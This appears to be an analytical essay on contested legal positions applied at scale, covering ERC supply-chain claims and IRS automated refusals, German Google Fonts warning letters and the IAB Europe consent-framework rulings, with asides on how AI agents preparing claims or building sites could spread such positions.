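Donors could not reliably fix the clause themselves. In June 2020, Valley Park and its charity amended their deed to give the charity a proportionate share. Jones disregarded the amendment because a gift must meet the law's requirements when the donor makes it, and Valley Park had made this one in 2016.

Congress provided a way round this in the SECURE 2.0 Act, signed on 29 December 2022. It gave the Treasury 120 days to publish safe wording for two clauses, one on ending an easement and the other on changing boundaries. The IRS (2023) did so in Notice 2023-30, which appeared in its official bulletin on 24 April 2023. Donors had 90 days from that date to replace their original wording, and because the 90th day fell on a weekend, the deadline moved to Monday 24 July.

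Donors did not have to amend their deeds, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Safe harbor language issued for amending conservation easement deeds* (2023). If they did, the new wording had to take effect from the date the original deed was recorded. The statute could therefore cure the fault from the start, which Valley Park's private amendment could not.

The Act did not allow amendments by syndicated schemes that the IRS had already singled out, or by donors already contesting the loss of their deduction in federal court. These exclusions kept many promoters out, but they could also produce odd results among ordinary donors. Someone whom the IRS had audited early might be unable to amend a deed, while a neighbour whose deed had the same wording, but who had no court case, could still do so.

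For donors who qualified, one published text could repair the fault their deeds shared, but they still had to learn of the three-month window and record an amendment before it closed. An AI provider could help by recording which users received a clause and sending each of them the replacement. This would be harder if its agent had worded each deed differently, because someone would first have to find the defective versions.

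The repair was also possible because a deed stays in force for years, and the disputed sentence concerned a sale that might never happen. Congress could change the sentence retroactively without taking back money anyone had already received. If a user's tax return claims a deduction the law does not allow, new wording cannot fix it, and the user has to correct the return and pay the tax.

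## The Employee Retention Credit and mass-produced claims

During the COVID-19 pandemic, promoters told many small American businesses that late deliveries entitled them to the Employee Retention Credit. The IRS rejected that reading in a 2023 memorandum, before any court had ruled on it. Many of the businesses were still waiting for payment, so the IRS could refuse to pay and leave them to sue.

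The Employee Retention Credit (ERC) rewarded employers for keeping staff on the payroll in 2020 and 2021. Congress created it in March 2020 as a refundable credit against employment taxes, so an employer could receive more than it owed. By June 2025 the IRS had processed nearly 5 million claims, and employers had received about $283 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026) reports that this is more than triple the estimate when Congress extended the credit in 2021.

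Most employers could qualify in one of two ways. Either their gross receipts had fallen far enough, which for 2021 meant below 80% of those in the same quarter of 2019, or a government order limiting commerce, travel or group meetings because of COVID-19 had "fully or partially suspended" their business. For 2021 the credit was 70% of the first $10,000 of each employee's wages each quarter. A business with 20 employees who each earned at least that much could claim $140,000 a quarter, or $420,000 for the first three quarters.

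### How promoters sold the credit

At first, a business that took a pandemic loan from the Paycheck Protection Program could not claim the credit. Congress lifted that rule retroactively in December 2020, so these businesses could claim the credit by amending their earlier employment tax returns. About 86% of all ERC claims were made on amended returns.

Promoters offered to prepare Employee Retention Credit claims, often for a percentage of the refund. Many screened customers with a short standard questionnaire, and the IRS warned employers to distrust anyone who said they could determine eligibility within minutes.

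A fall in receipts can be calculated, but the suspension test left much room for argument. Congress had not defined "suspended" or "order". States, counties and cities had issued orders with different dates and exceptions, and the IRS had no central list of them to check claims against. A promoter could ask every customer whether the pandemic had disrupted its business and treat each yes as a partial suspension.

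Promoters could also tell employers that they had nothing to lose, which was partly true. Since 2007 the IRS had been able to charge a 20% penalty on excessive claims for income tax refunds, but Congress did not extend that penalty to employment taxes until July 2025. GAO explains that if the IRS caught a bad claim before paying it, the employer would probably face nothing worse than a refusal.

An employer that had already received the money had much more to lose. If the business in the example paid its promoter 20% of its $420,000 refund, it kept $336,000 but would owe the government the full $420,000 if the claim failed.

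IRS lawyers told GAO that the same vague wording had discouraged some employers from claiming a credit for which they might legitimately have qualified. One business could therefore get a refund it might have to repay, while a more careful one with identical facts got none.

### The supply-chain reading

The IRS's own guidance gave promoters a starting point. As Thomson Reuters' *Chief Counsel Provides Guidance on ERC Eligibility for Supply Chain Disruption* describes, Notice 2021-20 contained a limited exception for businesses that depended on a supplier. A business could qualify if a government order stopped its supplier from delivering critical goods and the business had to suspend work as a result, even though the order did not apply to it directly. The statute does not mention suppliers, so this was already a fairly generous reading.

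Promoters stretched it much further. Deliveries were late almost everywhere in 2021, and some government had usually closed a factory or restricted a port along the supply chain. Promoters argued that a government order had therefore partly suspended any business with late deliveries. Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Says General Supply Chain Disruptions Do Not Justify Employee Retention Credit* confirms that some tax advisers were telling businesses that general supply disruption was enough to qualify for the credit.

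To use the exception, a furniture maker that waited ten weeks for foam would have to identify the order that closed its supplier, show that it could not get foam elsewhere, and show that its own production had stopped for lack of foam. A questionnaire that covers only whether deliveries were late would not establish any of these facts.

The IRS's lawyers made these objections in memorandum AM 2023-005, dated 30 June 2023 and released three weeks later. They considered five hypothetical employers. Winston & Strawn's *IRS Cites Progress as House Committee Hearing Seeks Solutions* says these represented positions that taxpayers were known to have taken. KPMG's *IRS clarifies position on employee retention credit supply chain disruptions* (2023) reports that the lawyers did not find in favour of any of the five. Bloomberg Law's *Supply-Chain Snags Don’t Trigger Employee Retention Credit* (2023)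 quotes their conclusion that supply disruption by itself "does not rise to the level" of a suspension.

The lawyers also limited claims based on a real order. Kahn Litwin's *IRS Issues New Guidance on ERC and Supply Chain Disruptions* explains that an employer could claim only for wages it paid while the order was in force, even if the shortage lasted for months afterwards. An employer that found the goods elsewhere at a higher price had not suspended its operations. If the order closing the foam supplier lasted three weeks, the furniture maker could claim for at most three weeks, and it could claim nothing if another supplier had foam, even at double the price.

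The memorandum was internal advice. Lewis Brisbois' *IRS Guidance May Narrow Employers’ Eligibility For COVID Tax* notes that it was neither binding law nor a precedent, and an employer could still argue the point in court. But the IRS staff who decided claims worked from it, so for most claimants it had much the same practical effect as an adverse ruling. That November, the IRS rejected another popular reading in a second memorandum. Shaw, in *IRS Quashes OSHA Guidance Tactic for ERC Eligibility*, reports that it barred employers from treating communications from the federal workplace safety agency as government orders.

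### The halt and the automated refusals

In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims. It said it kept seeing claims based on supply-chain problems, which would "very rarely" qualify a business, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Citing rampant scams, IRS imposes ERC moratorium*. By late 2023 the backlog exceeded 1.1 million returns.

The IRS was partly to blame for the size of the problem. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS finished a required assessment of the credit's risks in February 2022, ten months late. The IRS also never asked employers on its forms whether they were claiming the credit because of a drop in gross receipts or a government order. It therefore had no simple way to identify the supply-chain claims, and there is no official count of them.

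During the halt, IRS staff and an AI program copied the paper returns into a database, and a computer model sorted the claims by risk. In June 2024 the IRS announced that 10% to 20% of the claims it had reviewed were in the highest-risk group and would mostly be refused. Another 60% to 70% showed unacceptable risk and needed more analysis, and 10% to 20% looked low-risk.

The refusals came through a program called Disallowance During Processing. It used risk filters to issue final denials automatically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Challenge to IRS Tax Credit Screening Tool Rejected on Appeal* (2026). Lundstedt's *Tri-State, First Source and the ERC refund clock* (2026) puts the number of refusals in the hundreds of thousands.

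Some of the IRS's screening relied on general assumptions. For example, most shutdown orders in the continental United States had ended by the third quarter of 2021, so the IRS assumed that most businesses could qualify after that only through lost receipts. This was a sensible rule of thumb, but it could lead the IRS to misjudge an employer in a county that had kept or reimposed restrictions.

By the end of 2025, the IRS said it had closed every claim except about 41,000 that were under examination or appeal. Tax practitioners dispute this. Accounting Today's *The ERC trap* describes claims that the IRS had not audited, refused or paid.

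### Withdrawing a claim or returning the money

From October 2023, an employer could withdraw a claim if the IRS had not paid it or the employer had not cashed the cheque. The IRS then treated the claim as if the employer had never made it and charged no penalty or interest.

Employers that had spent the money could use a voluntary disclosure programme, which ran from December 2023 to March 2024. They had to name whoever had helped them claim the credit and repay 80% of it, a discount offered because many promoters had already taken a share. The business in the example would repay $336,000, the amount it had kept after paying its promoter's 20% fee. A second round later in 2024, for 2021 claims only, required 85%. The business would then have had to repay $357,000, which is $21,000 more than it had kept.

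These terms were good for an employer that knew its claim was invalid. But many employers had only the promoter's opinion on whether their claims were valid, and a promoter paid by results had little reason to recommend withdrawal.

Some employers' claims were also linked because their payroll companies file one combined return for all their clients, which can cover thousands of them. A group representing such companies told GAO that a problem with one client's claim could delay everyone else's. In September 2024 the IRS let these companies consolidate their filings and withdraw the ineligible claims. An AI provider that files separately for each user would avoid this problem.

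### The 2025 statute

Congress settled many of the remaining claims with a statute signed on 4 July 2025, which bars the IRS from paying claims for the third and fourth quarters of 2021 that employers filed after 31 January 2024. The IRS (2025) confirmed in its FAQs that the bar applies even to employers who otherwise qualified.

The bar does not require employers to return refunds they had already received for those quarters, according to EY (2025), although the IRS can still challenge those refunds on other grounds. If two employers filed the same valid claim on the same day in February 2024, and the IRS paid one in June 2025 but had not reached the other by July, only the first would have a refund.

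Congress also gave the IRS more time to reassess claims for those two quarters. The limitation period, which would have ended on 15 April 2027, now generally ends on 15 April 2028, or six years after the employer filed the claim, according to Covington's *Reconciliation Bill Affects Pending ERC Claims, Cracks Down on ERC Promoters* (2025). An earlier House version would have reopened expired limitation periods for every quarter of the credit.

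The final version was much narrower, and RSM's *What you need to know about OBBBA* (2025) expected it to have minimal effect. That may be right for the programme as a whole, since the IRS had already paid out most of the money, but an employer with a valid claim filed after the cutoff date could still lose the credit. Congress also introduced penalties for promoters who fail to check their customers' eligibility, though the deadline for new claims had already passed.

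### Employers with sound claims

Nobody knows how many valid claims the IRS refused. In 2023 it cited tax professionals who thought that 95% or more of recent claims were ineligible, but that figure was anecdotal. The IRS never produced the estimate of improper payments that federal law requires.

Even an accurate filter can hurt the minority of employers with sound claims. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pending claims are sound, and a filter refuses 90% of the bad claims and 15% of the sound ones. It refuses 720 bad claims and 30 sound ones, so 96% of its refusals are correct. But about one in seven employers with a sound claim loses its refund, at least until it can persuade someone to look at its case.

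Others were still waiting when the filing window closed in April 2025, with more than 597,000 claims unprocessed, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The ERC Claim Period Has Closed* (2025). The service urged the IRS to finish processing them by the end of the year and to prioritize employers in financial hardship. It also asked the IRS to explain refusals more fully and publish regular progress updates. In February 2026, GAO found that the IRS had last published such an update in October 2024.

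Employers could also owe extra income tax while they waited for their refunds. An employer cannot both take the credit and deduct the same wages from its income, so the IRS expected claimants to amend their income tax returns and pay the difference. A corporation taxed at 21% that claimed a $420,000 credit would owe another $88,200, possibly years before the refund arrived. In March 2025 the IRS said employers could instead make the adjustment for the year in which it finalised their claim.

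After a refusal, an employer has two years to resolve the dispute or sue. Once that period ends, the IRS cannot pay, even if it agrees that the claim was valid. Appealing within the IRS does not extend the deadline, and the appeals office has been overwhelmed, according to Mondaq's *IRS Rolls Out Updated Extension Request Pathway For Denied ERC Refund Claims*. In April 2026 the IRS introduced a new way to request more time, but the employer and the IRS must both sign the extension before the two years run out. The deadlines for the 2024 refusals fall in 2026, and Williams (2026) warns in *ERC Filing Deadlines Raise Tax Adviser Liability Risk* that advisers may face liability over them.

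### Challenges in court

Companies that prepared claims have had little success challenging the IRS. Stenson Tamaddon, an Arizona firm that specialises in the credit, argued that the IRS should have consulted the public before issuing Notice 2021-20. A district court disagreed in June 2025, holding that the notice merely interpreted the statute, according to Tax Controversy 360's *The Employee Retention Credit* (2025). The firm appealed that September. In June 2026 an Ohio judge dismissed a payroll company's challenge to IRS guidance because the company had not shown that winning would resolve its own tax dispute, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Covid Tax Credit Guidance Survives Federal Court Challenge*.

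Stenson Tamaddon also joined another firm, ERC Today, in challenging the automated refusals. Both firms worked for a share of their clients' refunds and said the refusals were costing them income. In *ERC Today, LLC v. McInelly* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel found no evidence of this. The panel added that the IRS's procedures exist to protect taxpayers, and that the firms had expressly declined to sue on their clients' behalf. It did not decide whether the refusals were lawful, and it left the firms free to try again with better evidence.

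An AI provider could face the same obstacle. It may have the money to defend its reading of the law in court but no right to bring the case. A user with $500 at stake could bring it but has no reason to spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer. Employers with large ERC claims do have a reason to sue, and National Law Review's *The Employee Retention Credit* suggests that they use their refund cases to test the automated refusals.

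In these refund cases, courts have begun to settle what the statute means, without automatically adopting the IRS's view. In May 2026, the Court of Federal Claims departed from the IRS's definition of an "order", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *An Analysis of Proximate Causation and the Employee Retention Credit*. The same month, a Washington hospital's claim for $11.5 million survived the government's attempt to have it dismissed, though the hospital still has to prove its case.

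The supply-chain argument came up the following month in the case of RAAM Construction, a Los Angeles builder. RAAM had faced material shortages and late deliveries, and one of its projects finished two years late. Current Federal Tax Developments' *But-For Causation and the Essential Business Hurdle* explains that the judge interpreted the statute herself. She accepted that two of the stay-at-home orders RAAM cited were qualifying orders and that RAAM might have been partly suspended. She also rejected the government's argument that an essential business could not qualify.

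RAAM lost because it had no evidence that those orders, rather than worldwide shortages, had delayed its supplies. It had to repay $574,032.84 plus interest. The government had two years from each refund to sue to recover it, and it filed one day before the deadline for the first.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that the promoters' short version of the argument will fail. An employer with good records of a particular government order and a particular supplier might still win. Employers who relied on the same reading of the law could therefore get different results, although those who relied on a questionnaire may all lack the same evidence.

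### AI firms that prepare credit claims

Startups now use automated systems to prepare claims for other business credits, especially the research and development credit. Ryan Costello, a former congressman who runs a consulting firm, compared these startups to the ERC promoters in the March 2026 Bloomberg Government article that called for federal standards. He argues that they promise speed and savings while the business owner bears the risk of an audit. The article is an opinion piece that names no firm and gives no error rate, so it is only weak evidence that bad claims are widespread.

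The comparison is still reasonable, because deciding what counts as research takes judgment, as deciding what counted as a suspension did. An AI system that applies one generous definition to every client's projects can spread a contested position at least as fast as a questionnaire did. A firm that charges a percentage of the credit would also have the same incentive as the ERC promoters to find that everyone qualifies.

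But the research credit is an income tax credit, so the 20% penalty on excessive refund claims already applies, and a promoter can't honestly say that a client has nothing to lose. AI could also improve on the questionnaire. An agent preparing an ERC claim could have searched for the orders in force where each supplier operated, compared their dates with delivery records and told the furniture maker that its claim covered three weeks. That work was too expensive to do by hand for every small business. An agent that skips it could write a persuasive explanation based on the same thin answers, and the client might not notice until an audit.

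Costello wants preparers to disclose their use of AI and keep a human in charge, and he wants the IRS to give extra audit scrutiny to AI work that lacks proper supervision. The ERC shows a risk of that extra scrutiny. If the IRS treats a claim as suspect because of who prepared it, a business with real research and good records may wait years for its money because the preparer's other clients had neither.

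## Google Fonts and the German warning letters

Private claimants can act on an adverse ruling too. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation. In 2022 a court in Munich held that a website broke the law by loading fonts from Google's servers. Later that year, a man in Germany and his lawyer cited the right to compensation in letters to more than 100,000 owners of websites that did the same, asking each for €170.

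### How a font sends data to Google

Google Fonts is a free collection of more than 1,500 typefaces. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2022), explains that a site owner adds a short piece of code to the site's pages. When someone opens a page, the code makes their browser request the typeface from a Google server. The server needs the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to send the typeface, so Google receives that address on each visit.

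This is the default setting. An owner can instead store the font files on the site's own server, so that the browser never contacts Google for them. But some owners did not know they were using Google Fonts. Embedded services such as Google Maps load the fonts automatically, according to *Schriftarten sind nicht so banal, wie viele denken* (2022), a press release from Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI).

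The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest applies only if the use is necessary for that interest and the person's own rights do not outweigh it. According to the web agency Benic Solutions, many site owners relied on this basis, assuming that their interest in displaying the site correctly was enough as long as their privacy notice mentioned Google Fonts.

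There was also some doubt about whether the GDPR applied. Most home connections have a dynamic IP address, which changes, so usually only the internet provider can tell whose it was on a given day. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2016 that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the visitor identified. It had not clearly decided how this applies when the operator passes the address to someone else.

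A second CJEU judgment, *Schrems II* in July 2020, weakened the owners' position. It held that American law did not adequately protect Europeans' data and struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that many companies used to send data to the United States.

The owners had therefore all taken the same contested legal position by keeping the same default. Few of them had probably considered that using a font could raise a legal question.

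### The Munich ruling

In the first case, a man opened a website and noticed that it used Google Fonts, according to the law firm GÖRG's *Vorsicht beim Einsatz von US-Dienstleistern* (2022). The insurer HDI (2023) reports that the owner had not asked visitors for consent. The man sued to stop her from passing on his IP address.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for the plaintiff on 20 January 2022 (case 3 O 17493/20). The headnotes of LG München I's *Verletzung des Persönlichkeitsrechts durch Datenschutzverstoß* (2022) give two main reasons. Automatically forwarding a visitor's dynamic IP address to Google without the visitor's consent violates the right to control one's own data, which German law treats as part of a general right of personality. The site owner also had no justification for forwarding it, because Google Fonts also works without a connection to Google's servers.

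The court ordered the owner to stop, disclose information about the data and pay €100 in damages, according to Sonntag & Partner's *Sonderinformation Google Fonts Abmahnungen* (2022).

The judgment bound only the two parties, and other German courts were free to disagree. But its reasoning applied to any site that used the default setting without asking for consent. Sportbund Rheinhessen's *Abmahnwelle wegen DSGVO-Verstoß wegen Google Fonts*, a notice from a regional sports association, warned that if every visitor could claim €100, the total could quickly become very high. At that rate, a club whose site had 2,000 different visitors in a month would owe €200,000 for that month. This is theoretical, since each visitor would have to come forward and show some damage. Still, the sum at risk grew with the number of visitors, whereas a taxpayer who claims a doubtful $500 deduction knows the most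 extra tax they could owe.

GÖRG published its note on the case 13 days after the judgment. The main wave of letters came in the second half of the year, so website owners had several months to change the setting. Those who did not follow legal news had no particular reason to check it.

### A crawler and 100,000 letters

Private individuals and law firms based their demands on the Munich judgment, according to *Abmahnungen zu Datenschutzverstößen auf Webseiten vermeiden*, a notice from Lower Saxony's data protection authority (LfD Niedersachsen). *Beschluss VI ZR 258/24* (2025), an order of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), describes the best-documented campaign.

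The sender ran a web crawler on his laptop. This program opened web pages automatically and looked for code that loads Google Fonts from Google's servers. When it found a match, a second program visited the site from the sender's internet connection so that his IP address went to Google. His lawyer then wrote to the site's owner.

The letters said the client belonged to a group called IG Datenschutz, which worked to enforce data protection through the civil courts. They claimed the owner had violated the client's rights, and they cited German awards of up to €2,500 for various privacy breaches. The client would drop the matter if the owner ended the breach at once and paid €170 by a given date.

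One recipient later complained that letters had also gone to owners whose sites used other fonts or had inactive Google code. If so, nobody had checked the crawler's results by hand.

### What the letters could earn

If all 100,000 recipients had paid, the campaign would have brought in €17 million. At a court hearing in March 2023, the sender's lawyer put the actual takings at €340,000, though he indicated that the figure might be higher. That is 2,000 payments, or 2% of the letters. The court thought 2% was probably too low.

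At that rate, each letter brought in an average of €3.40. The campaign's costs are not public, but a rough calculation shows why automation mattered. If the software cost €20,000 and each letter cost €1 to print and post, the total cost would be €120,000, leaving €220,000 of the reported takings. The sender would break even if about 700 people, or 0.7% of recipients, paid.

Now suppose a person had to find, check and document each site by hand, taking half an hour at €20 an hour. Each letter would cost €11 with postage, or €1.1 million for all of them, and about 6.5% of recipients would have to pay for the sender to break even. The work would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years for one full-time employee. Few people would start such a campaign for claims of €170.

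The amount was also low enough to make paying attractive to recipients. Legal advice could easily cost more than €170, and a court case certainly could. For an owner who expected to lose €2,000 if the sender sued and won, paying would make sense only if the chance of that was above 8.5%. The real chance was probably close to zero, because the Munich court later concluded that the sender had never planned to sue more than a tiny share of recipients. But an owner did not know that 100,000 others had received the letter.

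### Rulings against the sender

Some recipients went to court themselves. One asked the Munich Regional Court to declare that he owed nothing, and it did so in March 2023. LG München I's *Unbegründeter Unterlassungsanspruch wegen der dynamischen Einbindung sog. Google-Fonts* (2023) decided the case on the sender's conduct, left open whether the site had broken the GDPR, and did not overturn the previous year's ruling.

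The sender argued that he had mainly wanted to draw attention to the problem, and that purely informative letters would have had no effect. He also said he had provoked nothing, because the sites were already breaking the law before he visited them. The second argument has some force, since the sites' code worked the same way for every visitor.

The court answered that the sender had never been personally affected, because he had not opened the sites himself and so could not have felt annoyed or uneasy about what they did with his address. It added that someone who deliberately exposes himself to a breach to make claims from it does not need the law's protection. The court distinguished him from a test purchaser, who buys something to prove that a trader is breaking competition law but wants the practice to stop. It inferred, partly from the number of letters, that the sender clearly put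 profit first, and it held that data protection law does not exist to give people an income.

Public prosecutors were also investigating. The court left it to them to decide whether the letters amounted to fraud or attempted fraud.

In Hanover, an owner who had paid the €170 in October 2022 asked for it back after reading about the campaign in the press. In July 2023 the local court ordered the sender to repay €70, which let the sender keep €100, the same amount as the first Munich award. A year later the regional court ordered the sender and his lawyer to repay the full €170 because they had intentionally harmed the owner in a way that offended good morals. According to TCI Law's *Damages for Google Fonts?*, the regional court found that the sender never had a claim because the IP address was not personal data in Google's hands, the sender had suffered no damage, and his claim was in any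 case an abuse of rights.

The first of those reasons conflicts with the 2022 Munich ruling that started the letters. If that reason is correct, the GDPR did not apply to the owners' use of Google Fonts, and the ruling was wrong.

Austrian companies received similar letters starting in the summer of 2022. Pressefeuer's *Rechtsmissbrauch bei Google Fonts gestoppt* reports that the letters affected thousands of companies and that a Vienna court ruled against the practice in January 2026.

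### The case before the EU Court

The sender and his lawyer appealed against the Hanover decision. On 28 August 2025, the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case and referred it to the CJEU (C-654/25). The German court asked when a transferred IP address is personal data, whether someone who stages a breach can suffer damage from it, and whether a court can refuse compensation because the claim is abusive.

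The Bundesgerichtshof doubted the Hanover court's view of the IP address. If a website only stores an address, the risk to the visitor depends on what that website can find out, but once it sends the address elsewhere, someone who receives it may be able to identify the visitor. It might therefore be enough that somebody, such as the internet company, can do so. According to heise online's *Google Fonts Warning Wave*, this approach would make a breach considerably easier to show than many courts had assumed.

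If only the abilities of the website owner and Google count, it is still unclear whether a theoretical possibility of identifying the visitor is enough. German authorities can obtain a customer's name from an internet company under certain conditions, for example when they investigate a crime. But someone must have kept the IP address long enough for the authorities to ask about it, and the lower courts had not established that anyone did.

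The CJEU considered a similar question of abuse in another German case. A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of an optician in Arnsberg and soon afterwards asked what data it held about him. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment of 19 March, *Ein Antrag auf Auskunft über die eigenen personenbezogenen Daten kann als missbräuchlich* (2026), a company can refuse such a request as abusive if the person makes it solely to claim damages afterwards. The Hanover court, however, had been unable to rule out that the sender of the font letters also wanted to alert website owners to a privacy problem.

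Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU on the case, gave his Opinion on 5 November 2026. Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* sets out his main points:

- A transferred address is personal data for the recipient if the recipient has means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the visitor. It can also be personal data for the website owner, if the owner knew or should have known that the recipient had such means.
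- A person who knowingly provokes breaches, automatically and repeatedly, in order to obtain compensation does not suffer damage that the GDPR compensates.
- A claim can be abusive even if money was not the person's only aim. It is enough if money was the main one.

The Opinion does not bind the judges, and the CJEU has not ruled as of December 2026. *Google Fonts*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that the Advocate General compared the practice to copyright trolling, and that owners who paid might be able to reclaim their money if the court agrees with him.

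Even then, the owners' position would remain partly unsettled. Szpunar's test for personal data depends on what a particular recipient can do and what the owner should have known about it. His view of abuse protects owners from people who stage visits to make money, but it would not stop a claim by a genuine visitor like the one who won in Munich. *Externe Schriftarten auf Webseiten bayerischer öffentlicher Stelle* (2022), the Bavarian data protection commissioner's guidance for public bodies in Bavaria, says that loading fonts from an outside server generally requires valid consent.

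### Changing the code

The authorities in Thuringia and Lower Saxony both recommended storing the fonts locally. This requires a little storage and maintenance, and web hosting companies published instructions. A website owner could do it without deciding whether the Munich court was right, and had little to lose, unlike a taxpayer who concedes a deduction too early.

Storing fonts locally protects a site owner only against claims about future visits. In the second Munich case, the automated visit took place on 17 September 2022 and the warning letter was dated 20 October. The owner then changed how the site loaded its fonts, but that could not remove any liability for the September visit. He owed nothing because the sender's claim was unsound. A claim by a genuine visitor from that day might have succeeded.

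A company that builds or runs many sites with an AI agent could change them all in the same way, perhaps within hours of a ruling. That speed could matter a lot when the claimants also use automated search. In the font cases, private claimants did not wait for a higher court to confirm the Munich judgment, and nearly five years later there is still no final ruling. British follower notices, by contrast, require a final ruling.

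### When an AI agent leaves no public trace

The sender could find the sites because anyone can read the code that a website sends to a browser. Most of the legal positions that an AI agent might take are not publicly visible in this way. A contract usually stays with the people who signed it. A tax return goes only to the tax authority, so a stranger could not search for everyone whose agent had claimed the same deduction. A public authority that receives the documents might still notice that many of them take the same position.

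Some of an agent's work is public, however, including websites, privacy notices, online terms of sale and job advertisements. If every site a coding agent builds loads fonts from an outside server, the agent recreates the situation of 2022, and its users may know even less about the code than site owners did then. Warning letters would probably still go to the users, although in the dispute over a standard for consent banners, the regulator acted against IAB Europe, which had supplied the standard.

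The abuse rulings would give these users only limited help, because they depend on a claimant who provoked the breach to make money. A tax authority that reassesses a return has not provoked a breach, and neither has an employee whose contract contains an unlawful clause drafted by an agent.

A legal position that leaves no public trace is harder for both claimants and users to spot. A website owner who heard about the Munich ruling could check the site's code or ask the hosting company to check it. Someone whose AI agent prepared a tax return or a contract may not know which reading of the law it followed, and would then depend on the provider's records to learn that a ruling affected them.

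## IAB Europe and enforcement against the provider

The German font letters went to individual website owners, but in a larger European privacy dispute a regulator acted against the organisation whose rules the websites followed. Thousands of websites and advertising companies recorded visitors' consent through a system run by IAB Europe, a trade association. In 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe and ordered it to fix the system.

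### How the consent framework works

Many websites sell advertising space by automated auction while a page loads. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) explains that the site sends a bid request describing the page and the visitor's device and rough location. The request often includes an identifier such as a cookie number. Advertisers decide within milliseconds whether to bid. OpenRTB is the leading technical standard for these auctions.

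EU law requires consent before a site stores or reads non-essential cookies, and under the GDPR that consent must be informed, specific and freely given. IAB Europe introduced its Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) in 2017 to help companies meet these requirements. The process has four steps:

1. The site shows a banner run by a specialist company called a consent management platform. The banner lists the purposes for which companies want the visitor's data, and the companies themselves, known as vendors.
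2. The visitor accepts everything, refuses everything or chooses among the purposes and vendors.
3. The platform encodes these choices in a line of characters, the TC String, and stores it on the visitor's device.
4. The site attaches the string to each bid request, so that vendors can check whether they may use the data.

IAB Europe writes the rules, keeps the list of registered vendors and can suspend participants that break the rules. BEUC, a consumer group that opposed the system, said in its press release *Decision against IAB Europe consent banners should shake up entire tracking ads* (2022) that the system was used by more than 80% of websites and apps in Europe.

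### The legal readings built into it

A website that adopted the framework also adopted IAB Europe's reading of privacy law, under which the banner gave the site and its vendors a valid legal basis for using the visitor's data. Vendors could also rely on legitimate interest instead of consent for personalised advertising. However, in a 2020 statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Online Ad Association Fined for Privacy Violation*, IAB Europe described the framework as a voluntary set of minimum practices that did not replace anyone's legal obligations.

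IAB Europe also maintained that it only supplied a standard and was not a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must have its own legal basis, tell people what it does with their data and keep the data secure. The courts later rejected IAB Europe's view of its role, but they did not decide whether each website had used its visitors' data lawfully.

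### The 2022 decision

People in several countries complained about the framework in 2019. Because IAB Europe is based in Belgium, the Belgian authority led the case under a GDPR procedure that lets one national regulator act for the others. The other authorities concerned endorsed its decision of 2 February 2022.

According to IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), the authority found that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller of it, meaning that IAB Europe helped decide why and how it was processed. The authority also held IAB Europe jointly responsible for what advertisers did with visitors' data afterwards, and concluded that it had no valid legal basis for any of this.

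The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit an action plan, according to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The authority also ordered IAB Europe to protect the strings from tampering, audit participants' compliance with the GDPR and stop offering legitimate interest as a legal basis, according to the IAB, its American counterpart.

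The fine was small for a system of this size. The orders mattered more, because IAB Europe could change its rules once and require every participant to follow them.

### What the courts upheld

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 the court found that the authority had not investigated the facts properly, and it referred two questions to the CJEU. The answers came in March 2024 in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024):

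- A TC String can be personal data for IAB Europe if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address and IAB Europe has reasonable means of identifying the person. It may need its members' help to do so.
- IAB Europe can be a joint controller even if it never sees the strings, provided that it influences why and how others process them and does so for its own purposes.
- Its responsibility does not automatically extend to what websites and advertisers do afterwards.

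The last point concerned only the GDPR. SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* notes that the CJEU left open any civil liability under national law.

On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, then decided the case itself and imposed the same €250,000 fine. IAB Europe's own documents required participants to give it information on request, so it had the means to identify visitors. IAB Europe also decided what the string contained and how participants had to collect and send it. The court therefore held that IAB Europe was a joint controller of the strings. It also found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing them and had not told visitors about its role. IAB Europe had checked the platforms' software before launch but had no effective way to detect false consent signals once the software was in use.

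The court did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the auctions. The authority had not shown that IAB Europe decided how advertisers used the data once a platform had created the string.

This undermined the action plan, which the authority had approved in January 2023 while the CJEU was still considering the case. IAB Europe appealed, and the authority agreed to suspend the six-month deadline for carrying out the plan, according to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* (2026). In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval. IAB Europe (2026) says that several measures in the plan assumed the wider responsibility that the court rejected, and that the authority had approved the plan without hearing its views. The authority must now make a new decision, almost four years after its first.

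A regulator that acts against the provider can therefore spread its own mistakes as well as correct the provider's. If the authority had not suspended the deadline, thousands of companies might have had to make changes that the authority had no power to demand from IAB Europe.

### What happened to the websites

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had campaigned against the framework, said after the 2022 decision that every company that had collected personal data through it must delete that data. IAB Europe disagreed, as VideoWeek's *IAB Europe Says There’s No Need to Delete Data Collected Through* (2022) reports. In its *APD Decision FAQ* (2022), IAB pointed out that the authority had not established a breach by any website, vendor or platform, but conceded that the decision hinted at possible orders to delete strings containing unlawfully collected data.

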